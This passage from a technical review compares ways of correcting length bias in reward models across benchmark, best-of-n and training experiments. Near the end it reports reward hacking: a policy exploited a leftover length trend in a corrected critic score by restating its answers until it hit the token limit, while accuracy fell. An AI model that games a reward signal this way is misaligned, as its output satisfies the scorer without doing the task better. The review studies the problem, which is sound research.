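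A difference of a few points in length-controlled win rate can reflect the length of the answers. The more a correction changes the length of answers, the less reliably this rate shows whether they improved.

### Re-tests on RewardBench and RM-Bench

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested RC-LWR on two reward models as a baseline for a rival method that edits the reward model's neurons. On RewardBench, excluding 500 examples set aside for tuning, RC-LWR raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. The correction seems to have worked, since accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.0% on pairs where the shorter response was better and fell only from 95.1% to 93.5% on the other pairs.

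The other model, the 2-billion-parameter GRM-Gemma2, fell from 89.0% to 88.7%. It was already about equally accurate on both kinds of pair, and RC-LWR made it slightly worse where the shorter response was better (89.3% to 88.4%) and slightly better where the longer one was (89.9% to 90.6%). A likely reason is that an accurate reward model gives short responses higher scores on RewardBench because they are better. The fitted curve then slopes down, and subtracting it gives long responses an undeserved increase in score. This may also explain why a few models lost accuracy in the original experiment.

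Shinoda and colleagues also used RM-Bench, which is a much better test of a length correction. For each of its 1,327 prompts, Liu and colleagues collected a correct and an incorrect response, then had GPT-4o write three versions of each: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and other formatting. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Both responses have the same style in the three "Normal" comparisons, the correct response is more elaborate in the three "Easy" ones, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in the three "Hard" ones.

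This design gives shorter responses almost no overall advantage. In the maths category, concise responses average 319 tokens when correct and 321 when incorrect, and formatted ones average 720 in both cases. In chat and safety, incorrect responses are somewhat longer. Always choosing the shorter response would get almost every Hard comparison right, almost every Easy one wrong and about half of the Normal ones right, for an average near 50%, so a correction can raise the overall figure only by making the reward model better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones.

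| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2 | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM-Gemma2 | Penalty of 0.001 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM-Gemma2 | RC-LWR | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Penalty of 0.001 | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | RC-LWR | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

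Before correction, both reward models were about 40 points more accurate on Easy comparisons than on Hard ones. An unbiased model would be equally accurate on both. For GRM-Gemma2, RC-LWR reduced the gap to under 3 points and raised overall accuracy by about 1 point.

The correction overshot for FsfairX, turning its preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones. The model became 20 points more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones. On Easy comparisons, where the correct response is the more elaborate one, the corrected scores favored the incorrect response 40% of the time. Gains on Hard comparisons and losses on Easy ones cancelled, so overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. On Normal comparisons, where style is held equal, FsfairX was right 75.7% of the time, and a correction that removed exactly the effect of style should have brought the Easy and Hard figures close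 to that. The crude length penalty did better than the correction, with 73.0% accuracy overall.

This overshoot is expected when the pooled curve is steeper than the trend within prompts. RM-Bench is prone to this problem because it mixes refusals of about 25 tokens with code answers of 500 or more. Shinoda and colleagues did not try fitting a curve within prompts.

FsfairX gained 3.4 points on RewardBench from the method but nothing on RM-Bench, so much of the RewardBench gain probably depended on short responses being right more often there. Length bias remains a problem, though. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which led RewardBench in December 2025, scored 96.6% there in the same study but only 52.4% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons.

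The method did worse when Zheng and colleagues re-tested it on maths solutions, where a program can check the final answer. Both RC-Mean and RC-LWR failed, and RC-Mean lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 44.8% to 40.4% with solutions from Llama-3-70B.

### What nobody has tested

No published work appears to have tested the subtraction's accuracy on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, or against newly collected human judgments of individual answers. The closest experiment is in *One Bias After Another*, which instead removed length by deleting the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates verbose answers from concise ones. This slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

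The same paper suggests that correcting a recent reward model with a pooled curve could make its length bias worse. On school maths problems, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored a concise correct answer above an incorrect one 81.2% of the time. When the researchers had the correct answer rewritten at more than twice the length, the figure dropped to 56.2%. The model therefore scores verbose answers too low, at least in maths. Yet its scores on RewardBench 2 correlate positively with length, at 0.37 over all responses together. Three reward models from the Skywork family show the same combination, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A curve fitted to those scores would probably slope upwards, and subtracting it would further lower the scores of long answers that are already scored too low.

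Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, whether accuracy or win rate, can always distinguish a removed bias from an overcorrected one, even if the true quality of every response is known. The difference appears in what a language model writes after it is optimised against the corrected score, and the test set does not contain those responses. They surveyed 30 methods for reducing bias and found that none was published with the evidence needed to distinguish the two. They advise testing a correction with at least two language models, under best-of-n selection or training, and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness.

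## Choosing the best of many responses

Best-of-n selection shows how a correction changes the answers people receive, which benchmark accuracy predicts only imperfectly. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between the models' RewardBench accuracy and their best-of-n performance was 0.75, and models with similar accuracy gave quite different results.

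Lamparth and colleagues therefore tested the fitted subtraction on choosing among 64 responses per prompt. It removed almost all of the correlation between score and length when responses to all prompts were pooled. But for most of the reward models, it strengthened the correlation among responses to the same prompt, which is the correlation that affects which response is chosen.

### Why only differences within a prompt matter

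Best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so raising or lowering the whole length curve doesn't change which one wins. The curve affects the choice only through how much it rises or falls between the candidates' lengths. If the candidates run from 800 to 1,200 characters, the curve outside that range has no effect.

A small within-prompt correlation can still change the length of the winner noticeably. If scores and lengths among the candidates are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the winner is longer than the average candidate by an expected

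ρ × m_n × σ_L,

where σ_L is the standard deviation of the candidates' lengths and m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m_n is 1.42 for 8 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. Suppose σ_L is 400 characters. With 64 candidates, a correlation of 0.1 makes the winner about 94 characters longer than average. A correlation of 0.7, close to what Singhal and colleagues found for their WebGPT reward model, makes it about 655 characters longer.

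We cannot use the pooled correlation for ρ here, because it includes differences between prompts. A simple alternative is to count how often the longest candidate wins. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, did this for 5,000 prompts with five candidates each. The longest candidate won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance, and the chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The paper concludes that length is not the main influence on the scores, which is reasonable, but the count still shows a clear preference for long answers.

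### The test with 64 candidates

The experiment appears in the paper by Lamparth and colleagues and in *One Bias After Another*, which uses it to compare the subtraction with a competing method. The papers share three authors, so the people who tested the subtraction also have a competing method of their own.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with known answers. The researchers fitted the length curve on 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested it on 512 others. For GSM8K, they used 512 questions for fitting and 807 others for testing. They used LOWESS with a bandwidth of 1/3, three robustness rounds and γ = 1.

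Four of the five reward models were close to the state of the art. Three of these are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and are built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and is also built on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

On the AlpacaEval test prompts, the mean absolute pooled correlation across the five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Huang and colleagues had always corrected the same responses they used to fit the curve, so this is evidence that a curve also works on new prompts of the same kind. That holds at least for the pooled measure, but the within-prompt correlations are less encouraging.

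| Reward model | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, corrected | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
| AllenAI | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |
| Average size | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.076 | 0.096 |

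The correction worked well on DeBERTa, which has the traditional preference for long answers. But for the four newer models, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.13 on AlpacaEval and from 0.02 to 0.12 on GSM8K.

On AlpacaEval, the correction made all three Skywork models switch from favouring long answers to favouring short ones. This happens when the pooled curve is steeper than the trend within prompts. By the formula above, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B would pick answers about 0.2 standard deviations longer than the average candidate before the correction and about 0.5 standard deviations shorter after it. The AllenAI model already favoured short answers, and the correction strengthened that preference.

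On GSM8K, the correction erred in the opposite direction. The newer models had almost no length preference beforehand, and the correction made all four favour long answers. Their fitted curves must have sloped downwards over most of the range of lengths, probably because harder questions get longer solutions and lower scores. After correction, Skywork-Qwen-8B's length preference was about equally strong on the two sets of prompts, but in opposite directions.

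This explanation fits the best-of-16 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which the subtraction often led to longer maths solutions. They also tried a fixed length penalty, which can never reward length. It led to shorter solutions in all six tests and changed accuracy by no more than 0.6 points.

### Whether the chosen answers were better

For AlpacaEval, the researchers compared the answer chosen with the corrected scores to the one chosen with the original scores. A length-controlled win rate above 50% means the correction helped. For GSM8K, they measured how often the chosen answer was correct.

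| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate of corrected choice | GSM8K accuracy, original | GSM8K accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

Most of these effects are small, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. The win rates are all within 2 points of 50%. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model lost 3.6 points, or about 29 of the 807 questions, while no other model's result changed by more than about 5 questions.

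The within-prompt correlation also predicts these results poorly. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest preference for short answers after the correction, yet its choices on AlpacaEval improved slightly. On GSM8K, Skywork-Qwen-8B acquired nearly the same preference for long answers as the AllenAI model but lost only 0.6 points.

Lamparth and colleagues report that every win rate in the table except Skywork-Llama's differs significantly from 50%. A win rate of 50.4% can be significant only if its standard error is at most about 0.2 points. If each of the 512 comparisons were a plain win or loss, the standard error would be 2.2 points. The error is lower when both sets of scores choose the same answer or when the judge gives graded preferences. Even so, the reported significance levels probably overstate the certainty of these small differences.

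The length-controlled win rate still depends partly on length, so Lamparth and colleagues rely as much on the within-prompt correlations as on the win rates in their negative verdict on the AllenAI and Skywork-Qwen-8B results.

They kept γ at 1, the setting meant to remove the pooled correlation, to see how this affected selection. A smaller value might have worked better. By a rough interpolation between the original and corrected results on AlpacaEval, the within-prompt correlation would reach zero at a γ of about 0.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.3 for the two Qwen-based models. For the AllenAI model, any positive γ strengthens the preference for short answers. No single γ would suit all the reward models, and finding the right one for each requires comparing responses to the same prompt, which the pooled fit does not do.

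All the candidates came from one model with a billion parameters, although the paper recommends using two or more models. A stronger model's candidates might show a different relationship between length and quality.

### Removing a length direction inside the reward model

The rival method in *One Bias After Another* changes the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a response. Just before its final layer, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The method looks for a direction in the space of these lists that separates long responses from short ones:

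p = (average h of long responses − average h of short responses), scaled to length 1.

It then removes the part of h that lies along this direction, and the final layer computes the score from what remains:

h_new = h − (pᵀh) p

The researchers call this mechanistic reward shaping. It does not require retraining, but it needs the reward model's activations, so it cannot be applied to a model that returns only scores.

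The method is closer to the fitted subtraction than it looks. In most reward models the final layer is linear, so r = wᵀh + c for some weights w and constant c. Substituting h_new gives

r_new = r − (wᵀp)(pᵀh).

Here pᵀh measures how verbose the response appears in the model's representation, and wᵀp is how many points the final layer gives per unit of that measure. Like the regression method, this method subtracts a length term from the score, but it uses pᵀh instead of the character count and takes the rate from the model's weights instead of a regression. If the final layer gives verbose answers fewer points, wᵀp is negative and subtracting the term adds those points back.

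For AlpacaEval, the researchers took the two longest and two shortest of the 64 answers to each of the 293 prompts used for fitting. Every prompt contributed equally to both averages, so differences between prompts cancelled out. The table gives the results on the test prompts.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate against original choice | GSM8K accuracy (original) |
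|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.005 | −0.005 | 54.4% | 36.4% (32.8%) |
| AllenAI | −0.011 | +0.001 | 46.2% | 71.3% (71.5%) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.087 | −0.007 | 51.5% | 68.5% (68.3%) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.032 | −0.008 | 51.7% | 71.9% (71.9%) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.041 | −0.013 | 51.8% | 65.7% (65.8%) |

The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and 0.007 on GSM8K, compared with 0.116 and 0.096 for the fitted subtraction. Choices improved on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, with no change in the average for the four newer models.

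The AllenAI model's win rate of 46.2% is the worst result for either method, even though its length correlation fell almost to zero. Removing the correlation evidently does not guarantee better choices. One possible reason is that the longest and shortest answers to a prompt also differ in quality, so the direction that separates them may also contain information about quality.

The internal method learned from contrasts within prompts, while the subtraction learned from all the responses pooled together. This difference alone could explain the subtraction's lower correlations, so the comparison does not show that correcting a bias in activations works better than correcting it in scores. A fairer comparison would use a regression on scores and lengths centred within each prompt, or standardised against reference responses, as Matrenok and colleagues did for evaluation. Neither paper tested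 such a regression.

*One Bias After Another* also examines how much of the length information lies along a single direction. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell verbose from concise answers using the activations, removed the direction it found, and trained a second classifier. They scored each classifier by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The first classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on the five reward models. The second scored 0.51 for the AllenAI model and between 0.59 and 0.66 for three others, so one direction held most of the length information in those four models. It scored 0.77 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which suggests that this model represents length along several directions.

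On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 79.8% to 77.9% and DeBERTa's from 26.4% to 24.2%. The Skywork models' accuracy changed by less than a point. The researchers describe the method as "non-inferior" to leaving the scores uncorrected, but they used that term for any loss of up to 5 points, which is roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

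Shinoda and colleagues edit activations more cautiously. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length and four other surface features, fewer than 2% of the total, and hold them at their median values. On RM-Bench, this avoided the overcorrection that the fitted subtraction caused but left most of the bias. FsfairX remained about 40 points more accurate when the correct answer was the more elaborate one.

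### How length-biased current reward models are

Current reward models favor long answers much less than those of 2023 did. Among the four newer models in the best-of-64 test, the strongest original within-prompt correlation was 0.134, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the tests by Singhal and colleagues. The prompts and language models differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

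Some newer reward models have the opposite bias and favor shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* tests for this with GSM8K solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping one correct and one incorrect solution from 100 attempts at each problem. The same model then rewrote each correct solution at greater length. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

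| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred | Verbose, after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, and its 83.7% came from choosing the longer text. The four newer models were between 7 and 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection in training data curated to remove the preference for verbosity. Padding may deserve a lower score, but a padded correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one.

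Removing the length direction recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the newer models and about a quarter of it for Skywork-Llama-8B. It barely changed their accuracy on concise solutions.

These results seem to conflict with the best-of-64 test, where the newer models had almost no length preference on GSM8K. But the rewritten solutions were nearly three times as long as the originals, and ordinary samples from one model probably vary much less in length. A penalty on very long answers may therefore have little effect on which of those samples is chosen.

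The pooled correlation on RewardBench 2, which is positive for all four newer models, does not show this fault. For the AllenAI model, removing the length direction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44 because it restored points to long answers. Someone judging the correction by the pooled correlation would think it had made the bias worse.

The fitted subtraction can therefore make this fault worse, as it did for the AllenAI model on AlpacaEval. It is better suited to reward models that clearly favour long answers. The FiMi-RM method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* improved length-controlled win rates in best-of-8 selection, but the researchers deliberately started with reward models that had this bias.

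Before applying a length correction, a developer can sample several answers to each of a few hundred typical prompts and measure the within-prompt correlation between reward score and length. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on GSM8K, this correlation was −0.005, so there was almost nothing to correct, and neither method improved the selection of answers.

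## Training a model on the calibrated score

Unlike best-of-n selection, training on a score changes the language model itself. Huang and colleagues trained chat models on calibrated scores offline, meaning they scored a fixed set of answers once and trained the models only on those. The resulting models wrote shorter answers and did better on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on the raw scores.

Online training is harder because the policy keeps writing new answers, which may differ from the ones used to fit the length curve. No published online run appears to use a preference reward model corrected by regression. The closest experiment corrected the score from a network that predicts whether a maths answer is correct. The policy exploited the length trend that remained after the correction, until the researchers turned the corrected score into a yes/no reward.

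### Offline training with DPO

Huang and colleagues used two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM-Llama3-8B-sftreg. They subtracted a LOWESS curve from the reward scores, then used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the five answers to each prompt as a pair for DPO.

The subtraction works well with offline training. The curve covers every answer that the training uses, and DPO depends only on which answer scored higher, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter.

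Taking the best and worst of five also makes a length bias show up more strongly in the pairs. The chosen answer is longer than the rejected one by an average of 2 × 1.16 × ρ × σ_L, according to the formula for best-of-n selection with m_5 = 1.16. With ρ = 0.3 and σ_L = 300 characters, the gap is about 210 characters. DPO trains on about 60,000 pairs with this average gap.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average answer length in characters in brackets.

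| Training | Llama, FsfairX | Llama, GRM | Gemma, FsfairX | Gemma, GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.9% (1,967) | 23.9% (1,967) | 47.0% (1,521) | 47.0% (1,521) |
| Raw scores (γ = 0) | 41.8% (2,404) | 41.0% (2,438) | 62.8% (2,365) | 63.2% (2,106) |
| γ = 0.2 | 42.6% (2,365) | 43.5% (2,375) | 64.0% (2,321) | 67.2% (2,117) |
| γ = 0.4 | 46.4% (2,340) | 46.4% (2,303) | 62.7% (2,570) | 67.0% (1,939) |
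| γ = 0.6 | 48.1% (2,194) | 49.8% (2,194) | 67.6% (2,028) | 67.3% (1,860) |
| γ = 0.8 | 50.3% (2,028) | 49.6% (1,986) | 68.9% (1,725) | 68.3% (1,638) |
| γ = 1 | 51.4% (1,867) | 50.5% (1,858) | 69.5% (1,798) | 70.5% (1,780) |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 50.0% (1,989) | 48.4% (1,996) | 67.5% (1,491) | 66.3% (1,426) |

The full subtraction raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, compared with training on raw scores. These gains are large, even though this win rate still depends somewhat on length. Some of the improvement came with little change in answer length. At γ = 0.4, Llama's answers with FsfairX were only 3% shorter than with raw scores, but its win rate was 4.6 points higher.

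The simple length penalty achieved about 70% of the average gain. It suited this experiment because the reward models' scales were moderate and about 80% of the answer pairs differed by less than 600 characters, which kept the penalty below 0.6 points for those pairs. The fitted curve did better in all four cases. Gemma's answers were over 300 characters longer with the curve than with the penalty, so the curve's advantage didn't come only from making answers shorter.

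Win rates were highest at γ = 1 in every column. Huang and colleagues did not train with higher values, so the best setting could be above 1. The results for Gemma are uneven, and its longest answers came at γ = 0.4 with FsfairX. The paper gives one result per setting, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be noise.

The researchers also averaged each model's results on eight benchmarks of knowledge, maths, reasoning and instruction-following, including MMLU and GSM8K.

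| Chat model and reward model | Before DPO | Raw scores | Penalty of 0.001 | RC-LWR (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Llama, GRM | 62.7 | 60.9 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.5 | 60.8 |
| Gemma, GRM | 63.7 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.3 |

DPO lowered the average benchmark score every time, but both corrections made the drop smaller. Gemma's score fell more than Llama's, perhaps because Gemma was trained with a higher learning rate. The corrected models therefore did not gain on AlpacaEval by losing more of their other abilities. The benchmarks are less useful for choosing between the curve and the penalty, whose scores were within about a point of each other.

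Reducing scores to "chosen" and "rejected" may bring some length bias back. Matrenok and colleagues used several methods to train policies on scores from ArmoRM, the reward model with a built-in verbosity correction. They computed each policy's implied reward, which measures how much more likely an answer became during training, and compared it with the answer's length. Implied reward trended with length in policies trained with DPO and a related method, SimPO, even though SimPO shortened answers overall. The trend was much weaker with QRPO and REBEL, which train on the scores themselves.

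A correction can leave the average margin at zero while the longer answer still wins most pairs. Suppose the longer answer scores 0.1 higher in nine pairs out of ten and 0.9 lower in the tenth. The margins average zero, but DPO trains on pairs in which the longer answer is chosen 90% of the time.

### New answers and an old curve

Some developers train in rounds, using the latest policy to generate the answers for each new round. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a length penalty in this setting. The researchers chose a penalty of 0.001 per character because it shortened answers most in the first round, and kept it for four rounds. Answers became only slightly shorter overall, and performance fell. Unlike a fixed penalty, a fitted curve could be refitted to each round's answers.

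PPO and GRPO change the policy after every batch, so a curve fitted before training can become outdated within a single run. In the GRPO run by Li and colleagues that doubled answer length, answers grew steadily throughout training. A curve fitted to the original model's answers would have had little data at the lengths reached later.

A small error in a thin part of the curve can have a large effect. Suppose only 2% of the starting model's answers exceed 3,000 characters, and the correction leaves these answers with an undeserved bonus of 0.5 points. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is

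π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π_ref is the starting model. With β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the relative probability of the long answers by e⁵, or about 148. If all else is equal, their share rises from 2% to 75%. With β = 0.5 it rises only to about 5%. The error would barely affect a benchmark based on the starting model's answers, because so few of them are long.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length coefficient that is zero on the responses used to fit the regression will generally not be zero on the trained policy's responses. More data from the starting model would help only at the lengths it already produces.

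The natural remedy is to refit the curve on recent answers during training. This needs little extra computation, since the reward model scores these answers anyway. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, which a fit centred within prompts requires. But refitting changes the reward for the same answer from one step to the next, and PPO's value network has to adapt to the change.

### Why group averages don't remove length

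GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, which might seem to make a length correction unnecessary. With calibrated scores, the advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

A_i = [(r_i − r̄) − (b(L_i) − b̄)] / s,

where r̄ and b̄ are the group averages of the raw score and the length curve, and s is the standard deviation of the calibrated scores. Subtracting an average removes only what all the answers share. Each answer has its own length, so the difference b(L_i) − b̄ remains. The correction therefore still works after centring, but any error in the curve also survives.

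Dividing by s can then magnify the error. If two answers are equally good and an error in the curve puts one ahead by 0.002 points, their advantages become +1 and −1, the same as for a lead of 2 points. On prompts where all the answers are about equally good, a tiny leftover length trend can determine which ones training encourages.

Researchers who train reasoning models often add a length term to a correctness reward, which *DLER* (2025) writes as R′ = R + L. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example of how group centring can then give a correct answer a negative advantage. Three correct answers have rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after a length penalty, and three incorrect ones have 0. The average is 0.255, so the longest correct answer, at 0.2, is below average. Its advantage falls from 1 without the penalty to −0.17 with it, so training discourages it even though it is correct. An overly steep length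 curve could likewise make training discourage a good answer from a chat model.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

The best policy depends on r / β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Subtracting a length curve changes the spread of the scores, so it can change how far the policy moves even if β stays the same.

Suppose length has a correlation of ρ with the raw score among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the within-prompt least-squares line multiplies the standard deviation of those scores by √(1 − ρ²). When the policy stays close to the starting model, its KL divergence from that model is roughly

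variance of the reward within prompts / (2β²).

With ρ = 0.7, the correction reduces the variance, and hence the divergence, by about half. A one-point difference in quality has the same influence as before, but the score no longer favours longer responses. Policies trained on raw and calibrated scores at the same β therefore move different distances, so comparing them at equal KL divergence would be fairer.

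A bad pooled correction can have the opposite effect. In the earlier two-prompt example, it changed the within-prompt slope from 0.001 to −0.00384. The scores within each prompt became almost four times as spread out, so the KL penalty would be about a quarter as strong relative to the reward.

GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, which cancels any change in their overall scale. But removing the length component makes the remaining quality differences larger in the normalised reward, by a factor of about 1.4 when ρ = 0.7, so the same β has less effect relative to them.

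Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the rewards before and after any correction. They also distinguish between overcorrection that comes from a change of scale and overcorrection that has removed real information about quality. Rescaling the reward can fix the first kind but generally not the second.

### A value network as the reward

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest online test of a fitted length correction. This group is different from the one that measured length growth with GRPO. Its method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), reuses the value network, or critic, that PPO trains to predict the final reward of an unfinished answer. When the reward is 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the probability that it is correct. Developers normally discard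 the critic after training, but RFPO freezes it and uses its prediction as the reward for further training, without checking any more answers.

The researchers first trained a model based on Qwen3-4B with ordinary PPO for 800 steps, using a program to check about 563,000 answers. They started the new stage with the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800. Each step in this stage used 1,024 answers of up to 5,120 tokens, with no KL penalty. They made only one update per batch because 23 of 29 earlier runs with several updates per batch had become unstable.

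The critic ranked answers well but was biased towards short ones. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem, it scored the correct one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 58% for always choosing the shorter one. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for the longest tenth. Most of this fall was justified, since accuracy fell from 92% to 14%. But the score also fell with length among correct answers alone and among incorrect answers alone, so some of the fall was not justified. For answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43.

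A pooled curve would have removed the justified part too. Li and colleagues instead estimated the bias separately for correct and incorrect answers, using 512 answers from the starting policy:

1. Divide the answers into ten groups by length.
2. In each group, compute how far the average score of the correct answers is from the average of all correct answers. Do the same for the incorrect ones.
3. Average the two differences to get the group's offset, b(L).

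The reward is then 1 if v − b(L) > τ and 0 otherwise, where v is the critic's score. The threshold τ is 0.5215, chosen so that the share of answers rewarded matched the share that were correct, 53.5%. This rule agreed with the checking program on 93.4% of the 512 answers.

This sample is small for twenty averages, with about 51 answers in each length group. If accuracy by length was the same as in the larger sample, the shortest group had only about four incorrect answers and the longest about seven correct ones. The offsets at the two ends must be quite uncertain.

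### Four runs without the threshold

To find out what the threshold contributes, Li and colleagues trained four policies directly on v − b(L). They fitted a new curve to about 12,000 finished answers and varied how much of it they applied. One run used none of the curve, one used all of it, and the other two used it up to 2,828 and 3,558 tokens, respectively, and held it constant beyond that.

The strength of each correction is how much it varied within a group of eight answers, as a share of the average score gap between correct and incorrect answers. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems. The starting policy scored 21.2%, and ordinary PPO with checked answers peaked at 25.0%.

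| Correction strength | Steps | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| 16% | 141 | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| 34% | 220 | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| 56% | 257 | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |

Without a correction, the policy wrote shorter answers, as the critic's bias would suggest. As the correction grew stronger, the drift reversed, and the correlation between correction strength and length change was 0.98 across the four runs. Every run lost accuracy after its peak, and three ended less accurate than the starting policy.

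The peak of 29.2% is higher than ordinary PPO's, but each evaluation had only 240 answers, so the difference is just ten correct answers. Picking the best of many evaluations also favours lucky results. Adjusted for this, the run's peak was 25.7%, compared with 21.4% to 22.7% for the runs with a threshold. The critic's scores may therefore contain useful information that the threshold removes.

The strongest correction was too small for some answers and too large for others, because one curve has to serve both correct and incorrect answers and the critic's bias differed between them. With the offsets used for RFPO itself, the correlation between score and length moved from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct answers, which left too much of the bias, and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones, which overshot. The policy could still gain reward by changing the length of at least some answers.

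In the 56% run, the policy learned to restate its answer. Li and colleagues inspected 256 answers at several points in training and found that the average number of restatements rose from 1.8 at the start to 4.1 at the peak and 67.9 at step 250. By then, 91% of answers never finished their reasoning section, and almost all of them reached the token limit. Across these checkpoints, accuracy correlated much more strongly with the number of restatements (−0.87) than with length (−0.51).

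Some common warning signs would not have revealed the problem. Word-for-word repetition stayed at about 1% or less, the randomness of the policy's outputs hardly changed, and the average critic score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate on training problems. Accuracy on held-out problems did reveal the decline, which is a good reason to measure it throughout training.

The critic became less reliable on these unusual answers. The area under the ROC curve for its scores fell from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250, but it did not decline significantly in the other runs that the researchers checked.

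They also tried group-relative advantages, as in GRPO, with the strongest correction. Accuracy peaked at 28.3% and ended at 15.8%. This run reached its best overall validation result at step 40 instead of step 110, but its answers also reached the token limit sooner, with over 90% cut off from step 150. This is only one run, but the result fits the algebra above, since dividing by the group's standard deviation can enlarge the length term.

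### Why the threshold kept length steady

A yes/no reward depends only on whether the corrected score clears the threshold. Scores of 0.80 and 0.85 both earn a reward of 1, and scores of 0.20 and 0.25 both earn 0. Changing an answer's length affects the reward only if it moves the score across the threshold, so a small length trend that remains after the correction has much less influence.

In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, the average answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value. The correction strength in these runs was 91%, higher than in any of the four continuous runs, so a weaker correction can't explain the stability.

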